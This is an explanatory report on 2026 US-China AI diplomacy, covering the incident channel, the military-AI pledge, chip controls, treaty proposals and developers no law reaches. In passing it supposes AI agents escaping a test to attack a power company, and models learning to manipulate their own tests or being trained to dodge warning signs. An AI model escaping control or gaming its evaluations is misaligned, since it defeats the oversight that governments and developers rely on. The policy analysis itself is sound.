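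Trump lowered expectations as the September summit began, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House that same day, so their positions were not identical.

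Two days later, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue in November on the technology's risks and benefits. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. China's one-page statement also gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

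A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call might convince Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the agreement doesn't require anyone to make the test safer, and either side can refuse to answer a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

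The reports from Shenzhen in November seem to contradict one another. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", though they had not discussed what the minimum was. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

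Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced a third result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said at one point that this applied to "any military decisions" and at another that it applied only to major operations. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

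These accounts are compatible if the guardrails are only an idea that both leaders like. Trump can reject global rules and still favour some minimum that he and Xi haven't defined. The September results have much better support, because both governments put them in writing:

| Reported result | Best evidence for it | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Written statements from both governments | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
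| Dialogue on AI (September) | Written statements from both governments | What it could decide |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions (November) | Bessent's television interview | Which decisions count and how anyone would check |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump's television interview | What the minimum is |

None of the four requires a company in either country to test, delay or withhold a model, and a government that ignored them would face no agreed penalty.

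Meanwhile, the United States was using its strongest source of pressure, access to advanced chips, for another purpose. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200 and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while building up their own industry.

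These restrictions may slow China down, but they give its developers no reason to adopt a safety standard. A Chinese company can't get better chips by testing its models more carefully. To use chips to enforce a standard, Washington would have to offer some of them in return for compliance, which would also help a rival catch up.

### What a binding agreement might look like

OpenAI proposed international standards in September, but a company's proposal can't oblige anyone to follow them. Governments would have to turn the standards into national law, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do with its rules.

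Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two governments could agree on when to slow down, even if they can't agree on how fast AI should move. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing much more of the research on new AI, or models getting better at manipulating their own tests. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was arriving faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or stop specified work before a model gained that ability. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that it makes sense for each side to comply without trusting the other.

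This is the compliance condition applied to governments. A country gives up little until the warning signs appear, so signing should be relatively easy. But it must then make the whole sacrifice at once, just when a lead in AI seems most valuable. Each government would also have a strong reason to argue that the signs had not quite appeared. Clear, measurable signs would reduce this problem, though a developer might then train its models to avoid triggering them.

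Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. The FATF is an encouraging precedent because more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations, even though they are not a treaty. Each passes its own laws for its banks. The FATF publicly lists places with weak controls, and foreign banks and investors become more cautious about them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

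By 2022 the FATF judged that 76% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but it also found that many countries enforced them poorly. An AI version could let companies sell chips and cloud computing freely only to countries with a proper safety law. This would probably work well on a country that needs foreign chips, but much less well on the United States or China. It could also easily lead to good laws that are poorly enforced.

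One AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but China has not signed. The treaty lets each member decide how to deal with private companies and leaves out national defence, so it does little to bind frontier developers.

### Developers that no rule reaches

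The largest American companies face several overlapping laws. Other developers fall outside some or all of them, for four main reasons.

Some developers fall below the laws' revenue or compute thresholds. Z.ai's 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million), less than a tenth of the American states' $500 million threshold. DeepSeek's V3 falls well below the EU's compute threshold. The EU can still designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to recognise the danger first.

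A developer may also have nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company like that could have billions of dollars from investors but no revenue. The EU's duties begin mainly when a developer puts a model on the European market. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but that duty would not apply to a company with no revenue.

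Rules are even harder to enforce against foreign developers of open-weight models. Suppose a company with no office, staff or bank account in Europe publishes a model there for free. The EU could fine the company but might never collect the money, and a withdrawal order would not remove copies already downloaded. The rules for developers probably don't cover someone who removes the safeguards from a copy, either. The Commission generally treats a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the changes take more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less.

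Governments' own projects are the largest gap. The EU's law exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, American states have little power over federal agencies, and China's Interim Measures cover only services for the public. If an army trained its own frontier model in secret, none of these laws would require it to report an accident. The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent describes it, concerns how armies use AI in battle and would not limit what they build.
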